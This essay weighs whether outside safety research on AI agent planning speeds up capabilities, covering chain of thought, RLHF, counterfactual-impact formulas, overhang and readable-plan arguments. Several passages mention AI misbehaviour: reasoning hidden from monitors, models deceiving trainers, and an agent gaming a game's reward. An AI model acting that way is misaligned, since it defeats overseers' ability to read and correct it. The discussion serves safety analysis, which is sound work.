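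SWE-agent's special tools have lost much of their value too. In 2025 its developers released a version of about a hundred lines of code that gave the model only a command line, and it solved more than 65% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the benchmark. By then, models could work well enough with ordinary tools. ReAct's loop of thinking, acting and observing has lasted better, perhaps because any agent that uses tools needs something like it.

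Models may also eventually do less of their reasoning in writing. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, describes experts' worry that GPT-6 Astra is a step toward models whose reasoning nobody can read. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains that a language model processes text through a stack of layers, and a recurrent model sends its internal numbers back through some of them to do more thinking before it writes the next word. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that Astra's depth of computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's and that OpenAI is committed to keeping chains of thought interpretable. Astral Codex Ten adds that developers can't yet train a model to do all its thinking this way, because models learn to reason largely from human writing.

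If developers train models to do what a method does within two or three years of its publication, publishing it advances agents for a shorter time than one would expect from its fame. But developers may also have learned from the published method which behavior to train. Hardly anyone outside the companies can tell how often that happened.

### How much these cases show about safety research

Judging by their stated aims, none of the five papers was an attempt to prevent a catastrophe. Some did claim benefits that safety researchers care about. Wei and colleagues believed a chain of thought gave partial insight into a model's behavior, and Yao and colleagues showed that a person could correct an agent by editing its thoughts. Both presented these as extra advantages of a method that made models more capable. Astral Codex Ten calls the safety value of written reasoning a coincidence.

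In 2016, Christiano discussed combining chain of thought with task decomposition as a way to train more capable systems safely, but Wei and colleagues credited earlier research on math problems and on learning from examples in a prompt. None of the five papers was motivated by safety, so these histories can't show whether safety researchers tend to find planning methods that companies would have missed. The histories also leave out methods that nobody adopted, so they exaggerate how often published ideas reach products.

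### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Safety researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which isn't a planning method but helped make chatbots usable. In RLHF, people choose the better of two answers from a model. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then use its predictions as the reward for training the first.

Christiano wrote about the approach in 2015 and began working on it full time at OpenAI in 2017. He considered using simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, persuaded him to use feedback from real people. Geoffrey Irving then built a larger team to apply RLHF to language models, which Christiano later led. Ryan Lowe went on to lead the effort to put the results into OpenAI's products. The method needed little transfer between organizations because its developers already worked at the company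 that would sell it. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of an RLHF-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI also used RLHF to train ChatGPT, released that November.

Christiano defends the work by arguing that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until they have implemented basic solutions. Few people will take a speculative flaw in RLHF seriously if nobody has built RLHF. More ambitious proposals, such as having two AIs debate in front of a human judge, rely on the same components. As for spillover, he thinks companies would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially. Until then, they could have trained models to imitate good answers, which he thought worked nearly as well.

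Christiano's most persistent critic found this hard to believe after ChatGPT. ChatGPT seemed to differ from GPT-3 in little besides RLHF, yet it set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and the critic guessed that it had added about $10 billion to AI investment. Christiano credited its success to a free, easy-to-use interface and a public that hadn't noticed how good language models had become. They disagreed partly about what to count as AI investment. The critic was using a total of $200 billion to $500 billion, and Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised that total by 2 to 5%. They still disagreed about how many weeks sooner AGI would arrive because of ChatGPT, and how much of its success was due to RLHF.

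Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, was a rough test in February 2023, when it became notorious for hostile replies. The critic relied on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and concluded that the next-best method produced a commercially unviable product. Another participant thought Microsoft had just trained Sydney badly, since Google's LaMDA, also trained without RLHF, didn't repeat itself the way Sydney did. One chatbot with an unknown training method isn't enough evidence to decide between these explanations. A third participant suggested that the two methods may produce good answers about equally often, but that RLHF is better at preventing terrible ones. That would reconcile much of the evidence, because companies often hold back chatbots for fear of terrible answers.

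It is also unclear who else would have developed RLHF. The critic noted that Anthropic, whose staff came largely from OpenAI, was the only other company with its own RLHF system at the time. Christiano said that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have developed it anyway. The critic answered that Schulman was himself motivated by safety and might have held back if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF would remove an obstacle to commercial success.

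The critic recalled defenders of RLHF saying both that others would do the work anyway and that their own contribution made a difference. Christiano avoids outright contradiction by arguing that RLHF was sure to come, but that developing it early gave safety researchers a head start on what came next. By the same reasoning, an estimate for a planning project should count only the safety gain and spillover that occur during the head start, and the project is worthwhile only if safety researchers use that time well.

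Christiano had expected debate and task decomposition to start working with models about a hundredth the size they turned out to need. He concedes that most of the follow-up research didn't work well with GPT-3, so researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches suited to smaller models. He considers this the most compelling argument that the early work had little impact.

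Christiano thinks the main argument that safety researchers did harm is that they helped train language models at all. A researcher who joins a company to test a safety method also brings skills that the company can use to build more capable models, whether or not the method works.

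## How much outside research changes when large companies are already investing

The counterfactual impact of a research result is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the work. Suppose an outside group publishes a search procedure that detects commands likely to destroy customer records, and a company would have found the same procedure six months later. The group can take credit or blame for what agents do with the procedure in those six months, and for anything people build sooner as a result, but not for the decade of use that may follow.

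If nobody else would have found the procedure, its impact lasts longer, though not necessarily forever, because training can make a method redundant. So the period during which a discovery makes a difference is roughly

D = min(R, O)

where R is the time until someone else would have found the method and O is the time until agents no longer need it. A procedure that nobody else would ever find, but that better training makes redundant in two years, has a D of two years.

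D measures only how long agents have one extra method. Getting one search procedure six months earlier doesn't make agents as a whole six months more advanced, because they also depend on memory, tools, knowledge and many other things.

### An estimate for one research group

As an invented example, suppose five researchers of average output join a worldwide field of 1,000 planning researchers for a year. They would add 0.5% to that year's effective planning research. "Effective" here means weighted by each researcher's output, so someone with little computing power may count for less than a company researcher.

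Progress tends to grow more slowly than effort, because researchers duplicate each other's work and try the most promising ideas first. One simple way to model this is to make the rate of progress proportional to effort raised to a power λ. With λ = 0.5, doubling the effort speeds up progress by about 41%. If the group adds a fraction x to the effort and planning drives a share w of all agent progress, then over a year

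planning days gained = 365 × [(1 + x)^λ − 1]

overall days gained = w × planning days gained

With x = 0.005 and λ = 0.5, the group brings planning forward by about 0.9 days. If planning drives a fifth of agent progress, agents as a whole arrive four to five hours earlier.

| Illustrative case | Days of planning progress | Days of overall agent progress |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Returns of 1 instead of 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
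| Planning drives half of agent progress | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Everyone else's research effort doubles | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Group adds 5% instead of 0.5% | 9.0 | 1.8 |
| Base case plus a 1% chance of an idea six months ahead of its time | 2.7 | 0.5 |

The last row matters most for anyone deciding what to publish. A 1% chance of a six-month advance adds 1.8 days of planning progress on average, twice as much as all the group's ordinary work. Ninety-nine groups out of a hundred would never have such an idea, and their spillover would stay near the base case, but the other group would bring agents forward by over a month. Even that estimate may be too low, because a very good idea can affect more than planning, as chain of thought did. If the six months carried over fully to agents in general, the 1% chance alone would bring agents forward by 1.8 days on average, ten times the base case.

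In the risk calculation for a planning project, each lost month added 0.1 percentage points to the probability of a catastrophe, so losing 0.2 days adds about 0.0006 points. A modest safety gain could outweigh this, but the group's safety gain may be tiny for the same reason that its spillover is. Together, a hundred such groups would add 50% to planning research and bring agents forward by about 16 days, even though each group's share is negligible.

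### What the companies spend

Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft spent $207 billion on AI-related capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, up from $113 billion a year earlier, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) puts their planned spending for the whole year at $720 billion to $740 billion. These totals are a poor measure of investment in planning research, since most of the money goes into data centers and equipment that also serve customers.

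Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, compared with $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to its filing for a stock market listing, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude, or about $33 million a day at one company, before salaries. How much of that supports planning is unknown, and planning is hard to separate from the rest when a company trains a model by rewarding it on whole tasks.

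The companies' spending also overstates their lead in ideas. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* discusses "post-training enhancements", which are techniques for getting more out of an existing model. Many of these depend mainly on clever researchers thinking of new tricks. An outside group with a small budget may therefore add a noticeable fraction to research on scaffolds but almost nothing to research on end-to-end training. Its contribution to end-to-end training probably matters more, since the leading agents of 2026 seem to plan mostly by habits learned in training.

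### Research by the companies' own agents

Companies can now add research effort without hiring anyone. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figure uses a scale from the research institute Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement), and "leads" is AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work is at AL3 or above, meaning Claude at least does large portions of it under close direction, but none has reached AL5. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

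Anthropic based the measurement on its internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports the company's caveats that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. The figure also measures who does the work, not how fast research advances. Claude might lead thousands of small tasks that the staff wouldn't otherwise have done.

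But research could speed up a great deal before any of it reaches AL5. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* makes this point about an earlier Anthropic risk report, and also warns that staff surveys rarely give well-calibrated estimates of how much AI helps them. The newer index avoids that problem by using work records.

If research agents double the effective research effort elsewhere and an outside group doesn't keep up, the group's addition to that effort falls from 0.5% to 0.25% and its spillover halves. Companies would probably also rediscover its methods sooner. But a company with thousands of research agents can try out far more published methods than its staff could, so a paper that engineers would once have ignored is more likely to end up in a product. Outside groups can buy access to Claude too, but with far less computing power.

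### ARIA's cancelled award

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds speculative research, had to decide whether outside research was still worth paying for. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme aims to develop AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. In June 2025, ARIA invited proposals for a single £18 million award to develop the machine learning the programme needed, from the beginning of 2026 to the end of 2027.

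ARIA took the risk of spillover seriously. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), limited the funding to a non-profit organization in the UK. For-profit companies and universities could not host the research because ARIA didn't expect them to meet its governance and security standards, but they could set up a separate non-profit to do so. The team would work in a secure environment to prevent leaks of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or specific algorithmic ideas. Applicants could use up to 40 of their 50 pages on questions about the organization and only ten on technical questions. They also needed conditional promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders.

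For a technical question on counterfactual impact, applicants had to choose metrics for each objective, measure a baseline with off-the-shelf tools, and predict how the metrics would change over two years, given their own work and general improvements in AI.

By then, according to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, the agency had funded several teams, out of a maximum of five, to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. Applications were due on 1 October. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, the programme's director, David Dalrymple, explained why ARIA had cancelled the award.

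Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, and METR's measurements had also exceeded expectations. He now thought many of the capabilities the team was supposed to develop would "come online soon by default". He told two colleagues he would more likely than not select no team. One of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, asked why they didn't just stop. Dalrymple hadn't realized this was possible so close to the deadline, but he quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

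ARIA decided to expand the programme's mathematical toolkit instead. The toolkit had focused on controlling physical systems, and Dalrymple wanted it to cover software, hardware and groups of interacting agents as well. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a firewall mathematically proven to work, which could protect power grids and water systems that now communicate over the internet. He chose information technology partly because results come faster there, and he expected AI to change society sooner.

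Dalrymple canceled because he thought the award would add little safety, not because he thought it would do harm. He had lowered k_s, the fraction of the safety gain that wouldn't happen without the project. The same forecast lowers k_c, the corresponding fraction of the spillover. If both are near zero, the project has almost no effect on safety or spillover, and the decision depends on what else £18 million could pay for. For comparison, Anthropic spends more than that in a day on training, research and internal use.

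The decision rested on a forecast that nobody can check against what a funded team would have achieved. Dalrymple attributed his expectation that he would select no team to the pace of AI progress, but the quality of the proposals might also have influenced it.

The replacement has spillover too. ARIA plans to release the toolkit as open source, and Dalrymple expects leading AI companies to use it to train models in formal reasoning. He calls this a win-win because models better at proofs will make the toolkit more valuable. He also argues that a proof checker is harder for a model to cheat than ordinary software tests, since a proof has to cover every case. Both advantages could be real, but the project now depends on companies adopting the toolkit, so ARIA can't also assume that companies will ignore outsiders' work.

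### Can the work matter for safety and not for capabilities?

Researchers sometimes excuse safety work that also advances capabilities by arguing that others would make the same advances anyway. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), from Conjecture, an AI company concerned with safety, rejects this and several other arguments for advancing capabilities. Conjecture holds that anyone who sees more than a 10% chance of catastrophe from misaligned AGI should regard faster public progress toward AGI as obviously bad. It allows for exceptions, but wants much stronger evidence for them than people usually offer.

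A critic of safety-motivated capability research raised a more precise objection in 2026. Supporters of this research can be confident that companies are ignoring some useful skill and that a small team could improve it substantially. When the conversation turns to spillover, they say that a small team can hardly affect the leading agents, because companies have already spent billions of dollars and found the easy improvements. The critic finds it hard to hold these three claims together:

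- The research is very tractable.
- The skill that it improves overlaps with general capabilities.
- Nobody can find any more easy improvements to general capabilities.

If the first two claims are true, the project is itself an easy improvement to general capabilities, so the third is false.

A supporter can avoid this conclusion by giving up one of the claims. If the research isn't tractable, it will probably fail and waste only time and money, which the critic accepts as a real possibility. A supporter can plausibly deny the overlap for a program that only checks whether a database command will lose records, but not for a general planner, because companies are trying to improve planning. So for most planning research, a supporter who expects success also has to expect some spillover.

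The objection means we can't assume that a successful planning project has no spillover, but it doesn't show that the spillover is large. Two skills can overlap slightly or almost completely, and an improvement that is large for a small field of safety research can be small compared with everything the companies do. In the base case above, a group can succeed and still make agents arrive only a few hours sooner.

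A researcher who gives the two counterfactual shares different values also needs to explain why. One who sets k_c at a tenth because companies will do the work anyway needs some other reason to set k_s at a half. One possible reason is that companies put less effort into safety. Mint reports that in a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. The same extra computing power would therefore be about 16 times as large a percentage increase for safety work as for the rest. Anthropic calls its estimate conservative, and Business Today adds that some safety research depends more on people than on computing power, so the true ratio may be smaller.

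If a researcher's influence is too small for their work to do much harm, it is also too small for the work to do much good. In a debate about whether doctoral students should avoid capability research, one commenter observed that most people have almost no expected effect on how soon anything important happens, including a solution to alignment. Another thought that most machine learning doctorates barely advance capabilities, because the next general-purpose model makes their results obsolete. If that happens to a planning method, any safety benefit it offers will also be short-lived.

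### Where outsiders could have more influence

Supporters can answer that companies neglect some kinds of planning research, but this is a good answer only if supporters know why. Companies may neglect a planner that warns about harm to outsiders because their customers won't pay for it, in which case they probably won't rush to copy one. They may also neglect a search procedure because nobody has thought of it or shown that it works. In that case, a successful paper ends the neglect, and the researchers' counterfactual impact on capabilities is unusually high. The scratchpad and chain-of-thought papers, for example, dealt with a subject that was neglected when they appeared.

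The companies' head start is less reassuring once we consider open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. If OpenAI privately developed a planning method last year, publishing it now adds nothing to OpenAI's agents, but it could add a lot to agents that hobbyists, smaller companies or criminals build from downloaded models. Suppose the people improving such agents do a tenth as much planning research as the whole field. The group that added 0.5% to the whole field's research then adds 5% to theirs, and brings their agents forward by 1.8 days instead of 0.2. The critic who raised the consistency objection also suspects that the best open-weight models are easier to advance and quite dangerous. A day's progress in open-weight agents is important if the concern is break-ins and other misuse, but less so if the main concern is losing control of the most capable system in the world.

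Researchers with unusual ideas can more credibly claim that nobody else would have done the work. Companies may take years to rediscover an idea from an obscure branch of mathematics, and may never use it. Most such ideas therefore have no spillover, while a few account for most of the expected spillover, as in the last row of the table. A researcher can't assume slow rediscovery when arguing that the safety benefit is irreplaceable and fast rediscovery when estimating the spillover. It would be more consistent to test the idea privately and decide whether to publish after seeing how much it improves agents in general.

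### How to measure the difference

Most of the inputs to these estimates are guesses, but researchers could measure some of them with ablations, which remove one part of a system to see how much worse it performs. To test a planning method, they would run the same model on the same tasks with and without it, using the same amount of computing power each time. They would have to use current agents, because an advantage can disappear within a year, as the advantage of SWE-agent's special tools did.

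Researchers need many tasks to detect a small improvement. Suppose a database agent succeeds 60% of the time and the new procedure raises this to 65%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 1,500 tasks for each version, or fewer if they test both versions on the same tasks. An ablation also can't show what a model learned from a method during training. To measure that, a company would have to train two models, one with the method and one without.

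In an adoption audit, an auditor with access to a company's code histories and design documents could pick fifty recent improvements to an agent and trace where each came from. This would show how much outside research has contributed to agents, but not how much an average paper contributes, because it would miss the papers that led to nothing. To estimate an average paper's contribution, the auditor would start from a random sample of papers and look for traces of each. In either audit, the auditor could also find that the company had a method before outsiders published it, in which case the paper had no counterfactual impact on that company.

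Rediscovery lags are harder to study, because nobody can independently rediscover a method after reading about it. Known cases of independent discovery, like the two tree-of-thought papers that appeared in one week, overrepresent short lags. Groups that keep methods private could publish a cryptographic hash of a file describing each method, which is a short code that doesn't reveal the file's contents. When someone else announces the same method, the group can release the file to prove it had the idea when it published the hash. A few dozen such records would give a rough distribution for R, provided researchers also count the methods that nobody has rediscovered yet. The sample would still lean toward ideas that their inventors considered dangerous.

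A research group can more easily estimate O, the time until agents no longer need a method, by testing each new model without the method. The group keeps both the method and the test tasks private. Suppose a planning method raises today's best agent from 60% to 70% on a set of database tasks. If a model released five months later scores 70% unaided, the method gave a lead of at most about five months on those tasks. The test is less informative after the method is published, because the new model's developers may have used the method to train it.

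## Whether progress now slows progress later

A research group that advances agents by a day may bring dangerous AI forward by less than a day. If companies would have made the same improvement later, they will have one fewer easy gain left to find, and their slower progress then will offset some of the earlier speedup. Some people who worry about AI conclude that improving agents early could be harmless, or even good for safety. *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay from the research group AI Impacts, lists this among the common opinions on the subject.

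### Overhang

An overhang is a stock of easy improvements that nobody has made yet. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines it as the extent to which leading developers could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to. Most of the discussion concerns computing power. For example, if governments banned larger training runs for five years while chips kept improving, developers could train far larger models as soon as the ban ended.

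Paul Christiano applied the idea to agents in 2023, when companies were spending billions of dollars on larger language models. He argued that if they spent only millions on agents, and agent design mattered a lot for performance, then a small extra investment in agents could quickly make AI much more capable.

Suppose a language model is capable enough to move a database, but its scaffold does not reliably record which tables have been copied. Few companies sell agents, so nobody fixes this for three years. Then a startup makes a lot of money from automated database moves, investors fund competitors, and within six months engineers fix this problem and fifty others like it. Regulators and safety researchers have six months to react to three years' worth of improvement. If a few people had worked on scaffolds all along, agents would have improved gradually, and fewer of these problems would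 have been left to fix when the investment arrived.

### Christiano's numbers

Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow later progress by about half a day, an effect he called clawback. He was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days. He reasoned that AI also depends on slower processes, such as making chips, training researchers and building products. Making AI look a year better today speeds up those processes, but by less than a year.

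Clawback must average zero across all kinds of AI progress, so it can't be positive for every kind. If all of AI research moved forward by a day at once, dangerous AI would arrive a day sooner. Christiano expected clawback to be positive in areas with little investment, because those areas can expand easily later, and negative in areas with a lot. He thought it was positive for software and well below zero for computing hardware.

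Recovering half of each lost day later still leaves a net loss of time, so the argument also depends on later time being more valuable. Christiano expected far more technical work on AI risk once systems became dangerous, including laboratory studies of real failures. He guessed that a day at that stage would be worth about two days in 2023, and possibly much more. For policy, he thought a day in 2023 was already worth well over two days a few years earlier, and he expected the value of a day to double several more times.

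These guesses combine into a simple formula for each day of acceleration:

net value = r × v − 1

where r is the clawback in days and v is the value of a later day relative to a day now. His central guesses give 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, so the acceleration neither helps nor hurts.

| Illustrative case | r | v | Net value, in present days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's central guesses | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| No time comes back | 0 | 2 | −1.0 |
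| Low clawback | 0.25 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Later days are worth no more than present ones | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Highest clawback in his range | 0.9 | 2 | +0.8 |
| Later days are worth four present ones | 0.5 | 4 | +1.0 |
| Area with heavy investment | −0.2 | 2 | −1.4 |

The result is very sensitive to both numbers, and nobody has measured either. They also affect each other. If AI systems do most of the research in later years, more safety work gets done in each later day, but capability research also goes faster, so fewer of the lost days are regained. Christiano thought these two effects cancel out.

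The risk calculation for a planning project multiplies the harm from each lost month by 1 − r × v. Here r is the clawback, meaning the share of the lost time regained when progress slows later, and v is the value of a month later relative to a month now. At Christiano's central guesses, r × v equals 1, so spillover causes no net harm. If r is 0.25 and v is unchanged, half the harm remains.

The overhang argument alone left Christiano ambivalent about speeding up agents. His tentative guess that better agents were good on balance also depended on his belief that agents built from readable steps are safer than the alternatives. He was hesitant about deliberately accelerating agents for safety and strongly discouraged anyone from trying. He considered it a poorly leveraged strategy because capability researchers were already looking for the same improvements. The overhang argument was part of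 his case for publishing what agents can do, since it made him less worried that others would use the information to improve them.

He was also more pessimistic about AI progress in general. He thought that faster progress had probably been good until around GPT-3 and probably bad since then. He suggested that if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010, the world might have reached the capabilities of early 2023 by 2018 and then advanced more slowly, with more time to respond.

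### Planning overhang

In 2024, one writer made another argument for building agents early, based on language models that can plan but don't pursue goals of their own. People once expected the first goal-directed AI systems to be bad at planning, which would have given society some time to learn from weak ones. But if language models learn to plan first, the first goal-directed agents can use them and will be much more capable from the start. The writer called this stock of usable skill a planning overhang and suggested speeding up work on agents while slowing work on the models that plan for them.

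The author added that better planning models don't help people and agents equally. If people plan at a level of 100, an early agent at 20 and a language model at 80, the agent gains 60 points by consulting the model, and people gain nothing. If researchers then improve the model to 100, the agent gains another 20 points and people still gain nothing, because only improvements beyond 100 help both.

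If this is right, it counts against much planning research, because making language models better planners adds to the overhang. Research that gets them to pursue goals would reduce it. The argument also assumes that planning and acting are separate skills and belong to separate systems. By 2026, companies were training single models to do both, so much of the planning skill is already in use.

### Does early progress really slow later progress?

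Conjecture rejected the overhang argument in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. It argued that removing an overhang means discovering capabilities sooner, and that nobody can tell in advance which ones are safe. A technique that is harmless with one model may be dangerous with the next, and by then its developers will already know how to use it. Conjecture also argued that progress looks exponential until a line of research runs out, so a small early speedup can have large effects later.

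A commenter answered the last point with some mathematics. Suppose capability grows as

C(t) = C₀e^(gt)

where C₀ is its starting level and g its growth rate. A discovery that moves the curve forward by a time d makes it C₀e^(g(t+d)). Every later milestone then arrives earlier by exactly d. The difference in capability keeps growing, but the number of days lost stays the same. Conjecture's chart suggested otherwise partly because the "slight" increase it showed was as large as everyone's progress over a third to a half of the time left before catastrophe.

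This reply doesn't help Christiano much either. On a pure exponential curve, no lost time is regained later, so r is zero and each day of acceleration loses a full day. Time can be regained only if easy gains are limited or some slower process holds progress back.

Christiano replied in the comments that he considered it a strong bet that faster progress now means slower progress later, but he agreed that this didn't make faster progress good on balance. Conjecture's staff answered that he was treating the direction of the field as inevitable. In their view, GPT-2 and GPT-3 persuaded researchers to build ever larger general models, and without them the field might have turned to small, specialized ones. If they are right, early success in an area can create the investment that Christiano expected to arrive anyway.

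Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, described a similar risk in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs to study* (2023), which discusses two requests for research proposals. Even a study that only measures language models might reveal commercial uses and attract investors. Christiano accepted that better agents would bring more money into AI as a whole, but thought that spending it earlier would make it harder to increase spending later. This effect recovers only part of the lost time.

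Historical evidence for overhangs is weak. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside event caused a pause and rapid catch-up growth followed. The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and hardly resumed until 1963, when drivers began using jet engines developed for aircraft. Records then rose very fast for two years, though they didn't quite return to the old trend.

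Although that search concerned pauses, the land speed record also fits Christiano's argument about neglect. AI Impacts notes that few people were spending much on record cars. If the record had mattered more, someone might have fitted a jet engine sooner. An AI Impacts researcher also reported preliminary, unpublished data in the comments on Conjecture's essay. Large advances in AI and other technologies seemed to have no effect on the rate of progress afterwards, which would put clawback near zero. The data were incomplete, and nobody had analyzed them rigorously.

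An overhang also takes time to use up. *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an essay drafted in August 2023, argues that a pause would slow work on chips, algorithms, infrastructure and recruitment together, so developers couldn't catch up immediately. If using up the overhang takes as long as the final approach to superintelligence would have taken anyway, researchers lose none of their most valuable time. This objection is stronger for computing hardware than for scaffolds, because a chip factory takes years to build, while a company can copy a better scaffold in days.

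### Can people use the extra time?

The value of having more time later depends on whether people can use it. In his response to Cotra's survey, Nate Soares wrote that nobody had a workable plan for what to do once dangerous capabilities arrived. He predicted that developers would either continue anyway, perhaps training models in ways that defeated their own transparency tools, or realize they were in serious trouble and switch to a very different approach. He wanted hard limits on capabilities immediately. His doubt also fits his model of serial research, in which adding people near the end can't speed up the slowest work.

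Suppose there is a 50% chance that people can use the later time, and that a later day is worth two present days if they can and nothing if they can't. A later day is then worth one present day on average, so with a clawback of 0.5, the acceleration has a net value of −0.5 present days. To break even, a usable later day would have to be worth four present days.

Christiano could reply that visible danger prompts people to plan. Governments respond to capabilities they can see, and researchers can study a failure more easily in a system that exhibits it. But a commenter on Soares's earlier post pointed out that this strategy requires guessing which bottleneck comes last. If the guess is wrong, an advance meant to lengthen the final period by starting it sooner might shorten it instead. Soares confirmed that he also disagreed with relying mainly on safety work in the final period.

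### The premise of low investment in 2026

Christiano's case for clawback in agents depended on companies investing little in them. That is no longer true, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all sell coding agents and spend heavily on improving them.

Progress in between looks somewhat like the acceleration he warned about. Companies began training models to reason by reinforcement learning, and METR's time horizon has grown faster since 2024 than before. Neglected gains in training could explain some of that acceleration. But companies also used far more computing power, so the trend can't show how large the overhang was.

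Some overhang may remain. *Agency overhang as a proxy for sharp left turn*, an AI Safety Camp project proposal, hypothesizes that better prompts and scaffolds could greatly improve existing models. In a 2025 debate, one participant thought the overhang had stayed stable or shrunk since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning had already brought out the easily accessible capabilities. Spending much more computing power on each task might still give a preview of what models would do 6 to 12 months later, at a much higher price. A critic answered that an hour spent learning to write better prompts still brought enormous gains, and that people consistently underestimate the overhang.

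Another participant noted that Claude Opus 4 solved 67% of the problems in a software benchmark with only a command line, compared with 74% with a better setup. That gap is modest, but coding is where companies have worked hardest, and the gap may be wider for messy work. Anthropic had Claude run a small shop and attributed many of the model's mistakes to a lack of scaffolding and business tools.

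Even where easy gains remain, companies now have strong reasons to find them soon. If Anthropic would have fixed a weakness in its agents within six months, most of the returned time comes within those six months, when a day is worth about as much as it is today. The value of later time also falls as the dangerous period gets closer. If r is 0.1 and v is 1.5, each day of acceleration has a net value of −0.85. By Christiano's own rule about well-funded areas, r could even be negative. The overhang argument therefore mostly no longer holds for language-model agents, although someone who expects dangerous AI to be many years away could still defend a high v.

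### Less funded approaches to world modeling

The argument could still apply to kinds of world modeling that companies neglect, such as building a separate, explicit model of how a database responds to commands instead of relying on what a language model has learned. But it applies only if companies are also likely to invest later and can then make the improvements quickly.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that companies will eventually invest heavily in such an approach, and that if they do, each day of acceleration now would lead to 0.8 days of delay later. Then r is 0.24, and with a v of 2 the net value is −0.52. A later day would have to be worth more than four present days for the acceleration to break even. Early success could raise the 30%, but partly by attracting investors who would otherwise have stayed away, and r does not include the harm from their added investment.

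The overhang argument also depends on how quickly a method can be developed. Christiano thought that chain of thought and RLHF were especially bad to leave undone because they were fairly obvious and had short lead times, so others would quickly make up for any delay. But if an explicit world model needs ten years of new mathematics, a sudden increase in funding couldn't produce it in six months. The argument is therefore strongest for world-modeling methods that are both neglected and easy, which are also the methods that companies could copy fastest after publication.

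## The claim that agents with readable plans are safer

In 2022 and 2023, several safety researchers made their own versions of Christiano's argument that agents built from readable steps are safer than the alternatives.

In the database move, the hope is that the administrator will spot a risky step in the plan and remove it. For this to justify research on planning, five premises have to hold:

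1. People can read the plan.
2. The plan determines what the agent does.
3. Somebody, or some program, checks the plan before the agent acts.
4. Better planning lets weaker, safer models do the work.
5. Developers keep this design when it costs performance.

A readable plan can make an agent safer if the agent has to follow it and somebody checks it. Whether planning research makes the world safer also depends on which models developers use in these agents and whether they keep building agents with readable plans.

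### Four versions of the argument

Christiano's 2023 version of the claim was about agents like AutoGPT, an early scaffold that had a language model break a goal into steps. Such an agent takes steps that a person would rate highly given the goal, so the model's knowledge of what people find acceptable affects every step. Nobody has to turn the goal into a measurable score that the agent could learn to cheat. He added that better scaffolds would let developers reach a given level of ability with weaker models, which are less likely to deceive their trainers.

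*The spectrum* (2022), by the non-profit research lab Ought, focuses on two ways to train AI. Developers can supervise outcomes, rewarding whatever works, or supervise process, judging whether each step is the right thing to do. Engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope before launch because they understood its parts and deployment plan, not because they had watched many such telescopes succeed. An AI that reviews medical studies could similarly split the work into small questions, such as whether a study was randomized, and learn to answer each one from human examples. Ought called this approach "safety by construction" because it gives the AI no outcome measure to game. Process supervision would also suit tasks like forecasting a policy's effects over decades, where the outcome arrives too late to train on.

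Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) aims for a system that reasons in humanlike steps and whose abilities developers can keep within a human range. Conjecture uses the term "Magic" for any computation that works for unknown reasons, and wants developers to use as little of it as possible and record where they use it. It describes these systems as bounded rather than fully aligned, and concedes that a malicious user could still do great harm with them.

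The boldest numbers come from *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, by the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini. Their main example was a 2023 experiment in which 25 simulated townspeople kept their observations, goals and daily plans as English sentences, and a language model wrote each new plan from those sentences. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini contrasted this with an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to circle a lagoon and hit targets for points instead of finishing the race. They argued that a language agent told to win the race would not treat circling as a way to win.

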